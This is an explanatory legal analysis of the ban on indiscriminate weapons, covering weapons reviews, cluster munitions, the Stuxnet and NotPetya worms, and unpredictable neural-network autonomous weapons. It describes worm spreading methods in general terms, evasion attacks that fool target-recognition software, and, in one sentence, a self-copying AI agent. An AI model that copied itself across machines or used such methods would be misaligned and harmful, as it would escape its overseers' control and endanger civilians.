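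Dutch reviewers do not usually treat a weapon's reliability as part of the legal review, because procurement staff already check it for the safety of Dutch troops. Reviewers can consider reliability data if they have it. This approach is questionable because a bomblet that fails to explode is mainly a danger to whoever later finds it, and procurement staff focused on their own soldiers may not give that enough weight.

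Other states give their reviewers less power. In Belgium and Norway the review bodies only advise, though commanders usually follow the advice. Sweden's delegation is independent of the government and completes two or three reviews a year. Its findings are not binding either, but if a weapon fails a review, the delegation encourages the agency concerned to change the weapon's design or limit its use.

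### How many states carry out reviews

In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states that reviewed their weapons. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counts at least twenty: the original nine (Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States) and Argentina, Austria, Canada, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand, Russia and Switzerland. She interviewed officials in some of these states, but others, including Russia, only told diplomatic meetings that they complied. Buchan still gives "fewer than 20", but takes the figure from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019).

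The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so the list includes 18 of the 174 parties that Jevglevskaja counts, or about one in ten. Some of the others may rely on reviews by the states that sell them weapons, and many own few weapons that could raise difficult legal questions. Even so, most parties appear to be in breach of Article 36, which makes it hard to argue that the duty has become customary law. The United States denies that it is customary law, and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

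The reviews that do take place have no international oversight. The British campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, points out that there are also no agreed international standards and that states need not publish their findings. The ICRC (2016) urges states to share their procedures, but not necessarily the outcomes. A few governments have begun to compare methods. Fourteen states took part in a 2015 forum, which the UK government (2016) describes as an important step forward.

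### What manuals and reviewers condemn

Military manuals are more public than weapons reviews. In its study of customary law, the ICRC listed weapons that manuals, governments and others had called indiscriminate in some or all settings. The list includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, poison, landmines, booby-traps, cluster bombs, incendiary weapons, explosives dropped from balloons, the V-1 and V-2, Scud missiles and Katyusha rockets. The ICRC found too little agreement among states to conclude that all of these weapons breach the general rule.

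Many of the weapons that states have called indiscriminate were already restricted by a separate treaty or had been fired by an enemy. Britain, for example, named the V-1 and the Scud, which enemies had aimed at British or allied cities. It is very hard to find a public case of a government condemning one of its own weapons solely for being indiscriminate by nature.

That silence could mean that reviewers approve whatever their generals want, that designers fix problems before a formal decision, as the Swedish system encourages, or that services withdraw doubtful requests, as they can in the Netherlands. Dutch reviews often impose conditions, which suggests that reviews change how armies use weapons, but there is little evidence that the general rule often stops states from acquiring them.

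### Biological and chemical weapons

Separate treaties have removed far more weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and germs in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 did the same for chemical weapons and added international inspectors. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons stockpile declared by any party.

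Boothby explains in *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts* that these treaties do more than a rule about attacks because they are arms control agreements, which prohibit possession as well as use. A state that may not own a weapon cannot lawfully use it in any kind of war. Article 51(4) covers only attacks, so a government could stockpile anthrax without violating it. Article 36 would oblige a party to review the anthrax, but the general rule would not require anyone to destroy it.

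Germany has declared that the Protocol's new rules concern only conventional weapons, so it leaves even biological weapons, which it does not own or buy, out of its Article 36 reviews. On that view, the Protocol's effects test does not cover biological weapons, the standard example of a weapon that fails it.

### The cluster munitions dispute

Cluster munitions were a harder case because many armies owned them and considered them useful. One shell or bomb can scatter bomblets across a column of vehicles or an airfield, where a single large explosion would hit only part of the target. But the bomblets, including duds that explode later, have caused more than 24,000 recorded casualties worldwide and many more unrecorded ones, according to the ICRC.

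The 2006 war in Lebanon made cluster munitions an urgent issue. United Nations clearance staff estimated that Israel had fired up to four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, and that as many as a million had not exploded. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing states to negotiate one separately, and in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

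Much of the argument was about whether better engineering could solve the problem. Britain and several other states wanted to keep newer bomblets that self-destruct if they fail to explode on impact. Their main example was the Israeli-designed M85, which had a reported failure rate of about 1%. Norwegian People's Aid and weapons specialists examined strike sites in Lebanon and found that about 10% of M85 bomblets with the self-destruct device had failed. Britain gave up its remaining cluster munitions during the Dublin talks.

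The final treaty does not set a maximum failure rate. It prohibits cluster munitions but excludes from the definition those that have five features meant "to avoid indiscriminate effects" and the risks from duds:

- the munition contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
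- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which releases two sensor-guided submunitions against armoured vehicles, meets these conditions. The Orkan rocket, which carries 288 bomblets, falls far short of them. An inspector can check most of the conditions without knowing where the army plans to fire the weapon or what it hopes to gain.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil, South Korea, Ukraine, Turkey, Poland and Finland did not join the Convention on Cluster Munitions. The United States argued that cluster munitions save soldiers' lives and that replacing them with large single warheads could cause more damage to civilian areas. In 2008 it planned to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded by the end of 2018, but it dropped that deadline in 2017. The United States and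 others also tried to negotiate a weaker agreement that would have prohibited only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states opposed the draft in 2011, mainly because it would have given states a legal justification for using newer ones.

Russia used cluster munitions widely after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Ukraine used them too. In July 2023 the United States agreed to send Ukraine artillery shells with a stated failure rate of no more than 2.35%. Each shell carries 72 or 88 bomblets, so even at that rate it leaves about two duds. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into towns and to record where it used them so that teams could clear the duds later. A weapons reviewer might attach similar conditions, but these depended on Ukraine keeping its promises.

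Lithuania's parliament voted in July 2024 to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and on 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to withdraw. It had no stockpile, but its government argued that it could not safely give up a useful weapon that Russia had kept, and noted that Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Finland had never joined. Critics replied that, given its size and borders, Lithuania would be fighting on its own soil and would leave unexploded submunitions among its own people.

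Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states then left the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC (2025) warned of a "concerning retreat" by some states from disarmament commitments. Lebanon, by contrast, moved to join the mine treaty in May 2026. In *Lebanon's wartime decision to ban anti-personnel mines*, the Lebanese general Rizkallah (2026) traces that move to the country's experience of clearing contaminated land. The ICRC still counts 112 parties to the cluster munitions convention.

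### Do the separate treaties show that the general rule is weak?

Treaties that ban specific weapons may show that the general rule does very little by itself. If Article 51(4) had already made cluster munitions unlawful, Norway would not have needed to persuade 107 states to ban them. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1996, observing that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties. Governments that stay out of such a treaty can also cite it as evidence that the weapon was otherwise legal. And when a government faces a real threat, as Lithuania believed it did, the general rule doesn't stop it from acquiring the weapon.

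The other reading is that the general rule supplied the reasons for the treaties. The full title of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons refers to weapons with "indiscriminate effects", and the cluster munitions convention is based on the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. On this reading, its five technical features are meant to make a weapon pass the aiming and effects tests. Fewer and heavier submunitions that each target a vehicle are easier to direct at a military objective, and the electronic devices limit how long the danger lasts.

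The dates support this reading only for the later treaties. The treaties of 1925 and 1972 banning gas and germ weapons came before Article 51(4), and disgust at how those weapons kill soldiers was a large part of the motive. At most, those bans and the general rule grew out of the same concern about weapons that nobody can control.

The general rule clearly influenced how states treated mines and cluster munitions, but it also had a clear weakness. For thirty years, diplomats could agree that indiscriminate weapons were wrong without agreeing that any weapon in their own arsenals was indiscriminate. To agree on that, they needed casualty figures, field studies of duds and a definition an engineer could apply. The rule's strength is that a state cannot easily escape it. Lithuania may now buy cluster shells, but it remains a party to the Protocol, and firing them into a crowded town could still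 be an indiscriminate attack.

### What follows from a breach

Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a war, even when they act against orders. It also requires a party that breaks the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands". Under the general law of state responsibility, the state must also stop the violation. These duties are hard to enforce because international courts can usually hear a claim against a state only if that state has consented.

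Eritrea and Ethiopia did consent to a claims commission after their war of 1998–2000. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft had dropped cluster bombs around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele, killing 53 civilians. The commission found Eritrea liable in 2004 for failing to take all feasible precautions. It did not find that the pilots had meant to hit the neighbourhood, and did not need to decide whether cluster bombs were indiscriminate by nature.

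Individuals can also face trial. Article 85 lists grave breaches of the Protocol, which are war crimes. Every party must prosecute suspects or hand them over for trial, wherever the crime took place. An indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully, knows that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm, and causes death or serious injury. Article 51(4) has none of these conditions, so an officer who fires an unaimable rocket into a city and hits an empty car park has broken the rule but has not committed a grave breach. An officer who releases a germ believing that it will not spread beyond the enemy's barracks has not committed a grave breach either.

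The International Criminal Court has even less legal basis for enforcing the ban. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, makes it a crime to attack civilians intentionally, or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, but it has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Article 8(2)(b)(xx) covers "inherently indiscriminate" weapons only if they are already under a comprehensive prohibition and are listed in an annex to the Statute.

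That annex did not exist when the ICRC published its guide in 2006, and the amendments of 2010 and 2017 did not create it. Member states instead added crimes for particular weapons. As Boothby recounts, the 2010 amendment extended the existing crimes of using poison, poison gas and expanding bullets to civil wars. The 2017 amendments added biological weapons, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. These amendments apply only to the member states that accept them, and none covers cluster munitions, landmines or nuclear weapons.

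Even if the annex were complete, judges could not rule on their own that a new weapon was indiscriminate. States would first have to ban it by other means and then vote to list it. Until they do, a prosecutor has to use the weapon as evidence of another crime, much as the Yugoslavia tribunal did when it convicted Martić of attacking civilians. This can work when a commander knows how widely his rockets scatter, but it is much harder when the people who approved and launched a weapon can plausibly say they did not know what it would do.

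## Self-spreading computer code

Malicious code was the first software to which lawyers applied the effects test. They worry most about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without anyone having to send them. A worm spreads much like a contagious disease, but its designers can write limits into the code on where it may do damage and when it must stop, which nobody can do with a germ.

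In the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017), Marco Roscini, a professor of international law, divides a cyber weapon into three parts. A delivery system, such as an email or a malicious link, carries the code to the target. A navigation system gets it inside by exploiting weaknesses in the target's software, and a payload does the damage. The first two parts determine how far the code spreads and the payload determines the harm, so a worm can spread widely and damage almost nothing. Roscini would not call a program a weapon if it only steals information, as the spying programs Duqu and Flame did.

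### Rule 105 of the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known restatement of the law on cyber operations. Independent experts wrote it at the invitation of the cyber defence centre CCDCOE. It does not bind states, and according to its introduction it expresses only the experts' opinions.

Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano (2021), in *Limiting Viral Spread*, quote the manual's Rule 105, under which a cyber means or method of warfare is indiscriminate by nature if it fails the aiming test or the effects test. The manual's experts adopted both tests almost word for word, so the rule also leaves open what "consequently" adds.

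The Tallinn Manual 2.0 also narrows the rule by definition. Rule 103 covers only cyber means used, designed or intended to be used to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The manual does not count the destruction of data unless it leads to physical harm. A worm that wipes every disk it reaches may therefore fall outside Rule 105, however uncontrollably it spreads.

Kaminska and colleagues call a weapon that fails the first half of the rule a "shot in the dark". Roscini illustrates the second half with an example from the first edition of the manual, published in 2013. If attackers introduce malicious code into a closed military network, the code can spread freely without hitting anything civilian. He contrasts this with code that disrupts air traffic control and may be unable to distinguish civilian aircraft from military ones.

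Some governments have adopted the same general rule. Austria's 2024 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, prohibits cyber means that are "indiscriminate in nature". A 2011 United States Air Force instruction, quoted by Roscini, is narrower. It has reviewers ask whether a cyber capability can be directed at a specific military objective and, if not, whether it will affect military and civilian targets without distinction. A worm that reliably starts in an enemy headquarters and then ruins hospital computers might pass that check, because the instruction's minimum list has no separate question about effects that cannot be limited.

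### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel. Neither country was at war with Iran, so IHL may not have applied to the operation. A full legal assessment would also have to determine whether the plant was a military objective. Lawyers use Stuxnet mainly as an example of how designers can limit a worm.

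The plant's control network was not connected to the internet. According to Kaminska and colleagues, a mole visited several times to record how the equipment was set up, then carried in the first version of the worm on a USB drive. For a later version, the attackers infected the computers of five outside contractors and relied on the contractors to bring the worm inside. The worm also reached the contractors' other customers.

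In its *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. By the end of September 2010, the company had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries.

Hardly any of those computers suffered damage, because Stuxnet checked its surroundings before releasing its payload. It looked for a particular type of Siemens controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery. It then checked whether the controller was connected to a specific kind of frequency converter running at 807 to 1,210 Hz, the range that Natanz used for its centrifuges. The worm changed the speed of the machines only if both conditions held. The oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its systems but reported no damage.

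The designers also limited how far the worm could spread, though these limits were weaker. Symantec found that a copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers. That slows a worm down, but an outbreak shrinks only when each carrier infects fewer than one other on average, and the limit did not apply to copies that travelled over a local network. The worm was also set to stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. This is the same idea as the Hague rule that a drifting mine must become harmless within an hour, but Stuxnet's limit came about three years after its first known infection. The earliest known version, Stuxnet 0.5, had tighter limits. It copied itself only through the project files of Siemens engineering software and was due to stop spreading in July 2009. Later versions could spread in several more ways, presumably because their designers wanted a better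 chance of reaching the target.

Sources differ on whether Stuxnet's escape counts as harm. Symantec's engineers call the stray infections "collateral damage", but lawyers generally do not. Germany's *On the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) takes the position that malware does not violate the principle of distinction if it spreads widely into civilian systems "but damages only a specific military target". Roscini similarly considers that Stuxnet caused no more than inconvenience outside Natanz.

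Germany's position fits the text of the effects test, which code does not fail merely because it spreads. Proportionality, the test's main limit, covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. A dormant file that takes its owner an afternoon to remove is hard to count as any of these. Even the ICRC's 1956 draft, which was stricter about loss of control, concerned *harmful* effects that spread and endangered civilians.

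This may not apply to the next worm, for two reasons. First, Stuxnet was harmless elsewhere only because its check worked, and a civilian plant with the same controllers and converters, running at the same speeds, could have met the conditions by coincidence. Second, Stuxnet could change after release. Symantec found that infected computers contacted a server from which the attackers could send them new code to run. On computers with an internet connection, the attackers could have used this to limit the worm, or to make tens of thousands of harmless infections harmful.

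### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm had no such check. On 27 June 2017 it began destroying data in Ukraine, and within hours it was doing the same to companies around the world. EuRepoC (2023), a European research project on cyber incidents, links it to the hacking group Sandworm and to the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. British authorities judged the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible.

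The attackers started with M.E.Doc, Ukraine's most popular accounting program, which businesses there, including many multinational companies, use to file their taxes. They stole an administrator's login details, took over the server that sent out updates, and hid a way into customers' networks inside a routine update. Kaminska and colleagues report that the worm then searched each computer's memory for passwords, using a modified version of a tool called Mimikatz, and used them to log in to other machines on the network. It also used EternalBlue, a tool that exploits a flaw in older versions of Windows. An organisation that had installed Microsoft's patch for that flaw could still lose all its computers, because one unpatched machine might hold passwords for the rest.

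NotPetya encrypted the part of a computer's disk that the machine needs to start. It displayed a ransom demand, but the encryption was irreversible, so paying was useless. The Danish shipping company Maersk reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers, more than half the number of computers Stuxnet had infected worldwide by September 2010. The Cyber Escalation Atlas, an online catalogue of cyber incidents, puts the total cost at more than $10 billion, and most of the damage was outside Ukraine.

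Kaminska and colleagues find evidence of indiscriminate design at each stage. Choosing M.E.Doc gave the attackers access to thousands of civilian networks at once, the two methods of spreading took the worm as far and as fast as possible, and the code did not distinguish between victims before the payload ran. They note that the hidden update also collected the registration number that Ukraine gives every organisation doing business there, and take this as a sign that the attackers expected the worm to spread widely and wanted to know whose networks they had entered. More seriously, if the attackers could identify each organisation, they could probably have restricted the payload to a chosen list, at least on the networks they entered through M.E.Doc.

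The words "cannot be limited" are hard to apply to NotPetya. Its designers could have limited its effects but did not, and once they had released it, nobody could. If the weapon under review is malware in general, it passes easily, because designers can build in limits, as Stuxnet's did, but NotPetya as written has none.

Under the American any-use test, NotPetya's code would not be indiscriminate by nature, because an army could lawfully release it inside an enemy military network with no outside connections, where it would wreck only military computers. One reply is that the weapon also included the tainted update to M.E.Doc, the accounting software through which NotPetya arrived. Kaminska and colleagues define a cyber operation as a combination of spreading method, exploits and payload. They argue that distinguishing a weapon's nature from its use makes little sense for automated code,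 because the design determines the use. On that view, the version of NotPetya that arrived through M.E.Doc had no lawful use. A closed network also may not contain the code, since Natanz had one and a worm aimed at it still reached 155 countries.

Jeffrey Biller, a lawyer who has written on NotPetya with the Tallinn Manual's editor, similarly told CyberScoop soon after the worm spread (*Tallinn Manual author*) that it appeared to violate the bans on targeting civilian objects and on indiscriminate weapons, provided that it qualified as an attack. Governments were more cautious about the law. In February 2018 Britain condemned the worm's "indiscriminate design", and the United States called it "reckless and indiscriminate", but no state had formally declared it a violation of international law by the time Kaminska and colleagues wrote. Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security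 adviser, went further, saying that any malware that "propagates recklessly, without bounds" breaks every standard of proportionality and discrimination. Read literally, his statement would condemn malware that spreads this way even if it does no damage, and might cover Stuxnet.

### Evidence in the code, and reviews before release

A worm carries its targeting instructions, so anyone who recovers a copy can take it apart and see whether it checks for a target. Investigators can therefore learn more from a worm than from a bomb crater. Kaminska and colleagues want states to use such analysis to call out bad design, including in peacetime. They propose a non-binding norm that states should design cyber operations not to inflict damage indiscriminately. Careless coding would breach this norm even if nobody intended the harm.

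The proposed norm would be useful against another NotPetya, but it leaves a large gap. It requires only that the designers aim the payload at a particular system, and by design it does not separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. A worm that searched the world for one hospital and destroyed only its records would comply, so other rules would have to cover such an attack.

They also propose reviewing every operation before launch. Germany already regards legal review as necessary for new cyber weapons. It observes that developers usually tailor such a weapon to one target, so the review often coincides with planning the operation, when the target is known. Germany suggests mapping the target network beforehand, building in a way to deactivate the code, or configuring it to affect only the intended target.

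Lack of time is a practical obstacle to legal review. Programmers can change code in minutes, and a small change to a check such as Stuxnet's could remove the main feature that made the code lawful. According to Symantec's records, one version of Stuxnet appears to have infected its first computer twelve hours after its makers compiled it. Lawyers could have reviewed that version thoroughly only if they had already been working with the programmers for months.

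### When is a cyber operation an attack?

Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate *attacks*, so it applies to self-spreading code only if releasing the code is an attack. Kaminska and colleagues think IHL did not apply to NotPetya because the operation fell below the threshold for a use of force between states. This seems to confuse two questions that Michael Schmitt, who edited both Tallinn manuals, separates in *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law*. An "armed attack" allows a state to use force in self-defence, whereas an "attack" in IHL is a kind of operation within an armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict when NotPetya was released in 2017, and Biller had "no doubt" that IHL applied between them. An operation by one against the other could therefore be an attack under IHL without being an "armed attack".

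It is harder to say what "acts of violence" means when an operation causes no physical damage. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares states' published positions on international law in cyberspace. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published one. Of the 24 that mention the notion of an attack, six require something like physical damage for an operation to count as one, twelve accept less, and six leave the question open.

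| State | What makes a cyber operation an attack |
|---|---|
| Israel | Expected death, injury or physical damage; loss of function counts only if it results from physical damage or will lead to it |
| Denmark (2023) | Effects similar to those of a physical attack |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Effects comparable to those of conventional weapons |
| France (2019) | The target no longer provides its service, even temporarily |
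| Germany (2021) | Harmful effects on systems, on the information in them, or on objects or people |
| Pakistan (2023) | An attempt to delete, destroy or manipulate data essential to critical infrastructure |
| Austria (2024) | May be an attack if the aim is to disable the enemy's network |
| Colombia and Slovenia (2025) | Loss of function can be enough |

The count depends on how one reads some vague statements. New Zealand refers to physical damage, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and place New Zealand in the stricter group, while CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists it among the states that do not require physical damage. Most governments have taken no position, so there is little basis for calling either view settled customary law.

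Israel argues that armies have long jammed radios, spread propaganda and enforced economic sanctions without anyone calling these attacks, and that a definition covering every disabled system might include some of them. The first Tallinn Manual took a position close to Israel's, but counted loss of function as an attack if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. The ICRC considers any operation designed to disable a computer an attack, "whether the object is disabled through kinetic or cyber means".

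The ICRC has the better argument for long or serious disruption. If bombing a hospital's server room is an attack, it is odd not to count code that makes the same servers permanently useless. Biggio and Kastelic also note that few known cyber operations have caused physical harm, so the strict reading would exempt most of what armies do with computers. France's definition is probably too broad, since it includes temporary, reversible loss of service, which could cover jamming a radio for ten minutes. Germany at least excludes breaking into a network and copying data.

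Under either reading, an operation like Stuxnet, which set out to sabotage machinery, would count as an attack, and it passes the effects test. NotPetya fails that test, but the strict reading may perversely exempt it from the test, because a technician can usually wipe a disk and reinstall the software without replacing any part of the computer. The bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks would then not apply, though its users would still have had a duty to direct military operations only against military objectives and to take constant care to spare civilians.

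The same disagreement affects how much civilian harm counts once an operation is an attack. Only eleven states have addressed whether data is an "object" that the law protects. Seven think it is, in varying terms, two think it isn't, because nobody can see or touch it, and two want more study. Biggio and Kastelic imagine code that cuts the power to two data centres, one running military simulations and the other holding social security records, and starts fires in both. Everyone would call that an attack. But a commander who thinks data isn't an object could leave the lost records out of the proportionality assessment and count only the damage to the building and its equipment, plus any foreseeable harm to people from the loss of the records. The ICRC warns that excluding essential civilian data would leave "an important protection gap".

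States have not closed that gap in their negotiations. Several governments raised automated operations in a UN working group in 2020, and the Netherlands warned that those who launch independently operating code cannot control it afterwards. The point did not win consensus and appeared only in the chair's summary in 2021. A second working group finished in July 2025, and its only progress on IHL was to note that more states had published their views. A permanent UN forum on the subject began work in 2026.

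### Spread, harm and the two together

Code that spreads without causing harm passes the effects test, as Stuxnet did outside Natanz. Relying on this defense requires knowing why the code is harmless, because the claim is much weaker if it depends on an untested check or if the code can still receive new instructions. An AI agent that copied itself and could choose new actions on each machine would raise even greater concern.

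Code that does not spread can still be unlawful. In 2015 Sandworm used a program called KillDisk to delete data and disable computers at StarLight Media, a Ukrainian company, according to EuRepoC. If the damage stayed inside the company's network, the legal questions are whether the company was a military objective and whether deleting its data was an attack. Keeping code within one network also does not guarantee that its effects will be limited. In Roscini's air traffic control example, the failure of a single system could endanger every aircraft that depends on it.

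Germany condemns viruses "designed to spread their harmful effects uncontrollably", which describes code that both spreads and does harm, as NotPetya did. A designer can sometimes limit even this kind of code. If a worm wipes every disk it reaches but reliably stops after 500 computers, its user can estimate the worst case and weigh it against the military gain. Nobody who released NotPetya could have done that. The limited worm may still do excessive harm in a hospital network.

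## Whether an unpredictable autonomous weapon is indiscriminate

Engineers can analyze a computer worm's code to see how it chooses its targets, but they cannot read a neural network in the same way. A neural network's output depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training on examples, and its developers often cannot say why it labels one vehicle a tank and another a bus. Some networks also keep adjusting these numbers in use. A weapon that selects its targets with a neural network might do things nobody foresaw, and the ICRC argues that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covers some such weapons.

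### The ICRC's argument

The fullest version of the argument is in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the organisation published in October 2025 and has since updated. It has four steps:

1. IHL prohibits a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.
2. To direct an autonomous weapon and limit its effects, users must be able to understand, predict and explain what it does.
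3. Some weapons make this impossible, because their software is opaque or changes after activation, or because the units of a swarm interact in complex ways.
4. Those weapons are therefore indiscriminate by nature.

The first step restates the existing rule, so the dispute is about the other three. The ICRC does not condemn all autonomous weapons, among which it includes mines, some loitering munitions (which circle an area until they detect a target) and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Gisel, the ICRC lawyer, told Al-Monitor (2026) that the organisation wants to ban only two categories: unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people.

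The ICRC states its conclusion with varying confidence. The summary of its paper describes weapons that change after activation as "potentially" indiscriminate by nature. The main text describes opaque weapons as indiscriminate without that qualification, but calls learning swarms "likely" to be indiscriminate. The ICRC also requires that a weapon be capable of lawful use in *all* its normal or expected circumstances, which, read literally, is close to the every-use test.

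### Reliability, predictability and explainability

A weapon is *reliable* if it usually does what its designers intended under given conditions. It is *predictable* if its user can say beforehand what it will do where it will operate, including how often and in what way it will go wrong. It is *explainable* if someone can give the reasons for a particular result, such as the features that led the software to classify a vehicle as a tank.

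Predictability, accuracy and explainability do not always go together. The Orkan rockets that hit Zagreb scattered predictably but could not reliably hit a ministry. A neural network may recognise tanks correctly in almost every test although nobody can explain how. If a weapon records everything its software does, engineers may later be able to explain a mistake that nobody could have predicted.

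An "unpredictable" weapon may be one whose surroundings are uncertain or one whose own behavior is. The person who lays a landmine knows what will set it off, but not whether a soldier or a farmer will step on it. Much of the ICRC's paper concerns this uncertainty about surroundings, which affects every autonomous weapon, however basic. Machine learning adds uncertainty about how the weapon itself will behave.

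The German research institute GIGA (2026) claims that autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas. If so, users can predict that the weapons will be unreliable there. An army that knows this has reason enough not to use them in such places, whether or not anyone can explain the software.

Randomness is not the same as unpredictability. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) warns that artificial intelligence makes weapons far less predictable, particularly if it is "non-deterministic", meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. A coin toss is also non-deterministic, but anyone can predict roughly how many heads will come up in a thousand tosses. And a program that always gives the same answer to the same image can still surprise its user when given a new one.

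### How much a commander must foresee

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer the second step by arguing that the law has never required certainty. Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Combatants must make reasonable assessments in good faith, using the information they have or should have. The situation around a target can also change while a long-range missile is in the air, but that does not make all such missiles unlawful.

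The ICRC compares the use of an autonomous weapon that its user cannot understand or predict to "blind firing". Two examples that Buchan takes from Dinstein help show what this means. A soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into dense woodland is probably making an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that woodland, the same shot is probably lawful. She cannot see her target in either case, but the intelligence gives her good grounds to believe it is an enemy.

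The ICRC seems to accept this standard when it says that users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Elsewhere it is stricter and requires users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, wherever and whenever they occur while the weapon is active. This requirement is better read as covering only the strikes that a user can reasonably foresee. The ICRC applies that limit to changes in the surroundings, and no weapon with a sensor could meet the requirement if "possible" included every conceivable malfunction. On this reading, the ICRC and Trumbull roughly agree on the standard but differ over which weapons can meet it.

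### What test results can show

Testing is the obvious way to gain reasonable certainty about a weapon that nobody can fully explain. Suppose that a weapon picks the wrong target in a proportion *p* of its engagements, and that each error is independent of the others. The chance of at least one error in *n* engagements is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error in 100 engagements is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An army that uses the weapon widely should therefore expect it to hit some wrong targets, even though each engagement is very likely to go well.

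| Error rate | At least one error in 10 engagements | In 100 | In 1,000 | Tests without failure needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

The last column uses the conventional confidence level of 95%. A weapon with an error rate of 1% has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, so if a weapon passes 300 tests without failure, its testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 1%. If they plan to allow one failure, they need 473 tests to show the same thing.

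This result applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the testers divide the 300 tests equally among ten settings, such as fog, snow and city streets, each setting gets only 30. Thirty tests without a failure in one setting show only that the error rate there is below about 10%.

The errors may not be independent either. A weapon might work perfectly except in a kind of haze that occurs on one day in a hundred and makes it choose the wrong target every time. Its average error rate over the year would be 1%. But if an army used it 100 times on one day, there would be a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100 errors. Tests on clear days would never reveal the problem, and since every copy runs the same software, they would all fail together.

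An enemy can also create the conditions in which a weapon fails. Buchan describes "evasion attacks", which alter the appearance of a person or object to deceive the software, for example by making a school bus look like a military transport vehicle. The ICRC adds hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Unlike a shell's scatter, which depends mostly on physics and the weather, a recognition program's error rate depends partly on people who are trying to raise it.

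The share of an autonomous weapon's strikes that hit the wrong target depends partly on what the weapon encounters, so it cannot be worked out from error rates alone. Trumbull imagines a drone that circles an area, looks for enemy armoured vehicles and dives into them. Tests show that it correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes 10% of school buses for them. If drones of this kind come across 100 armoured vehicles and ten buses, they would attack about 99 of the vehicles and one bus, so about 1% of their strikes would hit buses. If the same drones come across 100 armoured vehicles and 1,000 buses, they would attack about 99 of the vehicles and 100 buses, so slightly more than half of their strikes would hit buses.

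### Does the user need an explanation?

Article 51(4) does not mention explanation, and good test results might be enough to show that a weapon passes both the aiming test and the effects test. The ICRC goes further. It condemns a weapon whose output a user cannot "understand, predict or explain", and the word "or" suggests that this includes a weapon whose output the user can predict well but cannot explain.

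Others weigh explainability against performance. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024) describes work by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, who derive a guideline from IHL for balancing the two. If the less explainable of two systems makes far fewer mistakes, a rule that always required the more explainable one could lead to more civilian deaths.

Buchan gives a good reason not to rely on test scores alone. A system may distinguish soldiers from civilians very successfully in tests, but without a sound technical explanation, that success may be "more luck than judgement". Suppose every armoured vehicle in the tests stands on mud and every bus stands on tarmac. The software could pass 300 tests by recognising mud, then attack a bus on a muddy farm track. Another 300 tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but an engineer who knew which features the software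 responded to would see it.

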